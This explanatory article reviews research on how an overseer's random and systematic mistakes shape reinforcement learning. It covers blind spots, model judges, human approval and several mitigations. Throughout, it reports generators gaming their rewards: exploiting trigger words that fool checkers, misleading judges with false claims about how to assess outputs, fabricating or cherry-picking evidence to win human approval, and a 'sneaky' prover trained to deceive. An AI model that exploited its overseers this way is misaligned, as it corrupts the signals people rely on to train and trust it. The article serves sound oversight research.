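The effect of an overseer's mistakes on training depends largely on whether the generator can find and repeat whatever causes them. If the overseer misjudges one solution in five, the generator can still learn well, but it can also learn to write little except wrong solutions that the overseer approves.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an overseer's mistakes *random* if their probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. Mistakes are *systematic* if their probability also depends on something else about the problem or the solution, such as the format of the answer. For example, a labeller who sometimes presses the wrong key makes random mistakes, while one who approves any solution that ends with "this checks out" makes systematic ones.

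### Why random mistakes mostly cost time

Suppose a generator receives a reward of 1 when the overseer accepts its solution and 0 otherwise. A correct solution then earns the true-positive rate (TPR) on average. A wrong one earns 1 − TNR, where TNR is the true-negative rate. The difference is

J = TPR + TNR − 1.

A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several solutions to the same problem and reinforces each according to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. If a share s of the solutions is correct, the average reward is s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR). Subtracting this average from the expected reward for each kind of solution gives an advantage of (1 − s) × J for a correct solution and −s × J for a wrong one. The gap between them is J, whatever s is. J also equals 2b − 1, where b is balanced accuracy, so it is the same factor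 by which a judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two generators.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this does over a whole training run. GRPO usually also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the gap but not its sign. In the paper's model, wrong solutions disappear if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. So as long as J is above zero, random mistakes change how long training takes but not the final accuracy. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as it would without mistakes.

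The delay can be longer than that late in training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong solutions eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps. If the judge rejects some correct solutions at random, the share falls in proportion to 1/t. Reducing it by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as many steps, rather than the 10 times as many needed with a perfect judge.

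Rad and colleagues randomly altered the verdicts used to train a small Qwen model to write Python. The model's accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. Real training runs end, however, so a model that learns more slowly can finish with lower accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0% when most of the mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without mistakes.

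### Noisy verdicts in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on simple programming problems, each with three tests. They corrupted the test results during training and then measured the model's score with the true ones. In other runs, a language model predicted the test results without running the program:

| Source of the verdicts | Best score |
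|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 |
| True test results | 0.90 |
| All results for a problem reversed, 10% of the time | 0.89 |
| All results for a single solution reversed, 10% of the time | 0.86 |
| Predictions by a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.87 |
| Predictions by a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.70 |

Reversing every verdict on a problem did little harm even at higher rates. At 30%, the average score late in training was about 2 points below normal, although with so few runs the true loss could be larger. Reversing verdicts on single solutions did more damage. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, reversing all eight verdicts leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Reversing only one makes that solution look much worse than the other seven, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference.

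The last row comes closest to scalable oversight, because the judge was smaller than the generator. Its task was still easier than most overseers' because it could read the tests. The score of 0.70 comes from a single run, and this judge may have made more mistakes than the larger one as well as different ones. Still, the paper's title fits its results with random noise much better than its result with a weak judge.

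Another result in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that real judges' mistakes are not random. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made a generator worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made random mistakes, equally often on correct and wrong solutions, J would be 0.62 and the generator should have improved at about three fifths of the normal speed.

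The evidence that training tolerates noise also rests heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test from completely random rewards and 29 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when another team reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, which still left J at 0.4.

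### How a blind spot grows

Suppose half of a generator's solutions are correct, and the overseer accepts 90% of the correct ones. Of the wrong solutions, 96% contain ordinary mistakes, and the overseer rejects 95% of these. The other 4% use a trick that always fools it. The overseer's true-negative rate is then 91% and its J is 0.81, which looks excellent.

Now let training favour whatever earns more. In a simple model of selection, each round multiplies the share of each kind of solution by e^r, where r is its average reward, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

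| Round | Solutions that are correct | Solutions the overseer accepts | Wrong solutions it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 91% |
| 3 | 89% | 85% | 55% |
| 6 | 93% | 90% | 7% |
| 32 | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| 60 | 6% | 99% | 0% |

The trick earns 1 every time, while a correct solution earns 0.9 on average, so the trick becomes more common every round. Accuracy improves at first because ordinary mistakes disappear faster than the trick spreads. By round 6, nearly all the remaining wrong solutions use the trick, J has fallen below zero, and accuracy starts to fall. The overseer's approval rises steadily throughout, so a developer who saw only that would not notice the decline.

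Rad and colleagues' rule holds in every round of this example, since accuracy rises exactly when the current J is positive. But J depends on which wrong solutions the generator writes, and these change during training. If the overseer accepted every correct solution, the trick would have no advantage over honest work, and accuracy would level off at 96%. In practice the trick may be easier to learn than the mathematics, in which case training would still favour it.

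Egashira and colleagues tested blind spots using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. They gave the checker one fault at a time. When it also accepted any solution containing the word "python", the generator learned to write code-like text with made-up output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. When the word was "Certainly", the generator began with it and usually still did the sum properly. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% because, once nearly every solution contained the word, the checker accepted them whether or not the arithmetic was correct.

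The outcome depended mostly on how often the untrained generator produced a trigger and whether solutions containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers caused collapse when those solutions were worse and a plateau when they were better. Rare triggers with worse solutions tended to disappear before the generator could exploit them.

A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much harm it did in training. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value caused training to plateau. One that accepted such answers on only one side of the true value made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the generator towards overestimating or underestimating.

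Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected every English answer, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. But if an overseer rejects every answer on a topic, the generator has nothing to learn from on that topic.

Naturally occurring blind spots can be just as destructive. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that could be fooled by a stock opening phrase, which eventually made up 94% of the generator's outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

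Some repeatable mistakes do not spread, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that wrongly passed about 15% of the programs that stricter tests rejected. Training did not increase the share of wrongly passed programs in any of three model families, and accuracy on other problems barely changed. Close to half of the reward for these programs still went to real bugs, concentrated on a few problems. A likely reason the bugs did not spread is that each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so exploiting it taught the generator nothing it could use on other problems.

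An overseer that shares the generator's false beliefs does a different kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A correction designed for random noise failed, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

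### Why hard problems need a stricter overseer

Some methods train only on the solutions the overseer accepts. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions to hard problems, 100 of them are correct, and the overseer accepts 90 of the correct ones. If it rejects 80% of the 900 wrong solutions, it accepts 180 of them, so only a third of the training data is correct. If it rejects 95%, it accepts 45 wrong solutions, and two thirds of the data is correct.

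| True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90 | 180 | 33% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 80% | 100 | 180 | 36% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.85 |
| 45% | 95% | 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.40 |

Selection multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR). On hard problems those odds start low, so a few more false acceptances matter much more than a few more false rejections. If only 1% of solutions were correct, the overseer would have to reject 99.5% of the wrong ones for two thirds of the accepted solutions to be correct. The overseer would therefore need to be most reliable on hard problems, where weak overseers struggle most. A stronger generator's mistakes are also harder to catch.

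The overseer in the last row has the lowest J, but it selects cleaner data than the first two. This may explain why some researchers advise maximising J while others advise making sure that accepted solutions are correct, a disagreement that Gupta and Joshi leave open. J is the right measure for reinforcement learning when the overseer's mistakes are random. A developer who can easily generate more solutions and trains only on the accepted ones should prefer the strict overseer.

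Blind spots are another reason to be strict, because false acceptances can become more common during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly argues that false acceptances teach a generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good work. But an overseer that accepts almost nothing provides little training data, and what it does accept may be limited to familiar approaches.

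### Training against a model judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general chatbot requests, which have no answer key. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the true standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to reason as the large model did. They then used each small judge's scores to train generators, which the large model evaluated.

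With judges that answered immediately, the generators' rewards kept rising, but the scores the large model gave them eventually fell. Judges that reasoned appeared to solve this problem, because the large model also gave their generators very high scores.

The researchers read the outputs and found that these generators had learned to mislead judges with false claims about how to assess the outputs, instead of doing what users asked. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and ranked above far more capable models.

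The researchers had already added instructions to the judging prompt to guard against such outputs. Judging in pairs did not help either, since a generator trained on pairwise comparisons also beat leading models on this benchmark. The two kinds of small judge had agreed with the large one about equally well on a fixed set of replies, so that test gave little indication of how differently they would behave in training.

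The second judge was no safeguard in this experiment. The small reasoning judges were trained on the large model's reasoning and may have acquired its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the two may also share weaknesses. A judge from another company might therefore not have been fooled. Still, the experiment shows that a high score from a stronger judge is not enough, so someone also has to read the outputs.

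### Training on human approval

People may be open to the same kind of manipulation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training. Participants had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

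For the passages, the reward came from one of two models of human judgment: one trained on evaluations of similar answers, and one trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward was a stand-in for human approval, namely passing the two easiest tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after |
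|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 43% to 59% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 41% to 48% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31% to 46% |

The participants also accepted wrong work more often. With the specific reward model, they approved 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%. The trained model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. The programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the participants' simple tests but failed on harder cases.

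Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in ‘Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF’ valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

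A failed replication of one setting doesn't refute the other two, but the bugs weaken the case for all of them. Experiments with model judges give better evidence that training on approval can reward wrong work. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy fell late in training as the generator learned to persuade a weaker judge. It is still uncertain how readily ordinary training teaches models to win people's approval for wrong work.

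### Exploiting rewards for steps

Rewarding each step gives the generator many chances to exploit the overseer's mistakes within a single solution. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the generator can increase it by adding steps that are true but useless. Jia and colleagues propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. When the estimates of that chance are accurate, this removes the incentive to add useless steps, because they don't change it.

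Gupta and Joshi report that one small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% when researchers trained it with a process reward model's scores as the reward for whole solutions. In another study, 43% of a generator's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its solutions. Rephrasing leaves the logic unchanged, so that part of the gain must have come from wording. One process reward model that had resisted deliberate attacks still failed in training.

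Step rewards can also do worse than an answer key without any dramatic collapse. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the generators had already seen many of the answers before reinforcement learning. These are average accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Trained on mathematics | Trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Score from a process reward model | 52.8% | 47.8% |
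| Answer key plus comparison with made-up reasoning | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Their comparison method (last row) helped most in medicine, where the process reward model did worst. Giving the judge an example of made-up reasoning to compare against may make it harder for the generator to exploit the judge's preferences.

One way to limit the damage is to use step scores only when the answer key gives no signal. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses a process reward model's step scores only on problems where every attempt fails. The method avoided the exploitation seen when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward. But it needs an answer key, so it can't help an overseer who doesn't have one.

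### Solutions that a weak judge can check

Developers can also train the generator to write solutions that are easier to judge. In a *prover-verifier game*, a generator called the prover writes solutions for a small verifier to judge. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tested such a game on grade-school mathematics in 2024. They rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier scored highly, which had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

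The sneaky prover searches for errors the verifier misses, so that the next round of training can teach the verifier to catch them. The helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can still tell apart from deceptive ones. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

The game needs known answers to train the verifier and to reward each role correctly, so it doesn't work on problems that nobody can solve. The hope is that a generator trained to write clearly on problems with known answers will also write clearly on others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also points out that the method aims for readable reasoning, which is not the same as true conclusions.

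### Labelling only the easier problems

An overseer could label only problems it can judge well and rely on the generator or reward model to apply what it learns to harder ones. This is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. The selection example shows its appeal. When an overseer accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises from a third to 82% as the share of correct solutions it is given rises from 10% to 50%.

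Whether what a reward model learns on easy problems carries over to hard ones depends on the mistakes that hard problems involve. A model that has learned to spot arithmetic slips may fail to detect that a proof overlooks a case. It may also have learned that short, tidy solutions are usually right, which is less true of hard problems.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge matched the answer key on a broad set of problems but became overconfident on hard ones. The researchers had adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions to competition problems, and the adjustment did not fit the problems that the generator usually failed. The generator still improved, so the judge's skill partly carried over. A developer who has labelled only easy problems therefore also needs at least a few reliable labels on hard ones to find out how far to trust the judge on the rest.

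### Updating the judge during training

Since training changes which mistakes the generator makes, a judge should be tested and retrained on the generator's latest work. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that credited medical answers for meeting criteria. The judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

Egashira and colleagues tested the simplest kind of update, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one every few steps. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the generator usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything and gave no training signal, so the generator learned only from the perfect one.

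Retraining the judge on the tricks that have fooled it can also work, at least for a while. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, this cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining also depends on someone noticing that the judge has been fooled, which is hard when the flaw is a subtle gap in a proof rather than an empty answer.

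### Expressing doubt

An unsure overseer could abstain, and the developer could leave the solution it was judging out of training. This makes the remaining labels more reliable if the overseer tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Abstaining doesn't help when the overseer is confidently mistaken.

Letting the overseer abstain can also encourage a generator to write confusing solutions when it can't solve a problem. In GRPO, leaving out a solution has roughly the same effect as giving it an average reward, so a solution too confusing to judge does better than one that is clearly wrong and gets rejected. Treating abstentions as rejections removes that incentive, but it also penalises correct solutions that are hard to follow.

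The available evidence on abstention is indirect, but it suggests that judges who abstain could often have judged correctly. In Landesberg's experiment, ties worked like abstentions, and GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two replies that it had scored equally. Its accuracy on those pairs ranged from 66% when the replies were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart, so discarding all the ties would have lost many correct judgments.

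Letting the overseer report a probability keeps this information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a majority vote among a generator's own answers as the answer key, then added a verifier that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Giving extra weight to the votes it approved improved training in all 15 combinations of model and test, whereas discarding the answers it rejected made training worse. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge also reports probabilities. Their average error during training was 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the same underlying model read in the usual way.

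### Requiring several judges to agree

If two judges make different mistakes, requiring both to accept a solution removes many false acceptances. Suppose the overseer that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones is paired with a second one that has the same rates. If their mistakes are independent, the pair accepts 81% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones. When 10% of solutions are correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises from 33% with one overseer to 69% with two. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.42, it rises only to 47%.

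Correlations of this size are common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a standard formula to convert n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

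*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found shared errors among nine judges that each classified the same 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. A rule that accepted only unanimous verdicts could therefore have been wrong on up to 15% of the items it accepted.

A more varied panel does not guarantee better verdicts either. Adding small models to a panel of leading ones brings in more independent evidence, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%). The small models made different mistakes partly because they made more mistakes overall. For filtering training data, the more useful measure is how often all the judges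 accept the same wrong solution.

That measure can also change during training. Requiring the judges to agree removes the reward for tricks that fool only one of them, so the generator gains most from tricks that fool them all. Gupta and Joshi found two studies on combining judges with correlated errors. One had good results and the other had small gains, but neither used the combined verdicts to train a generator.
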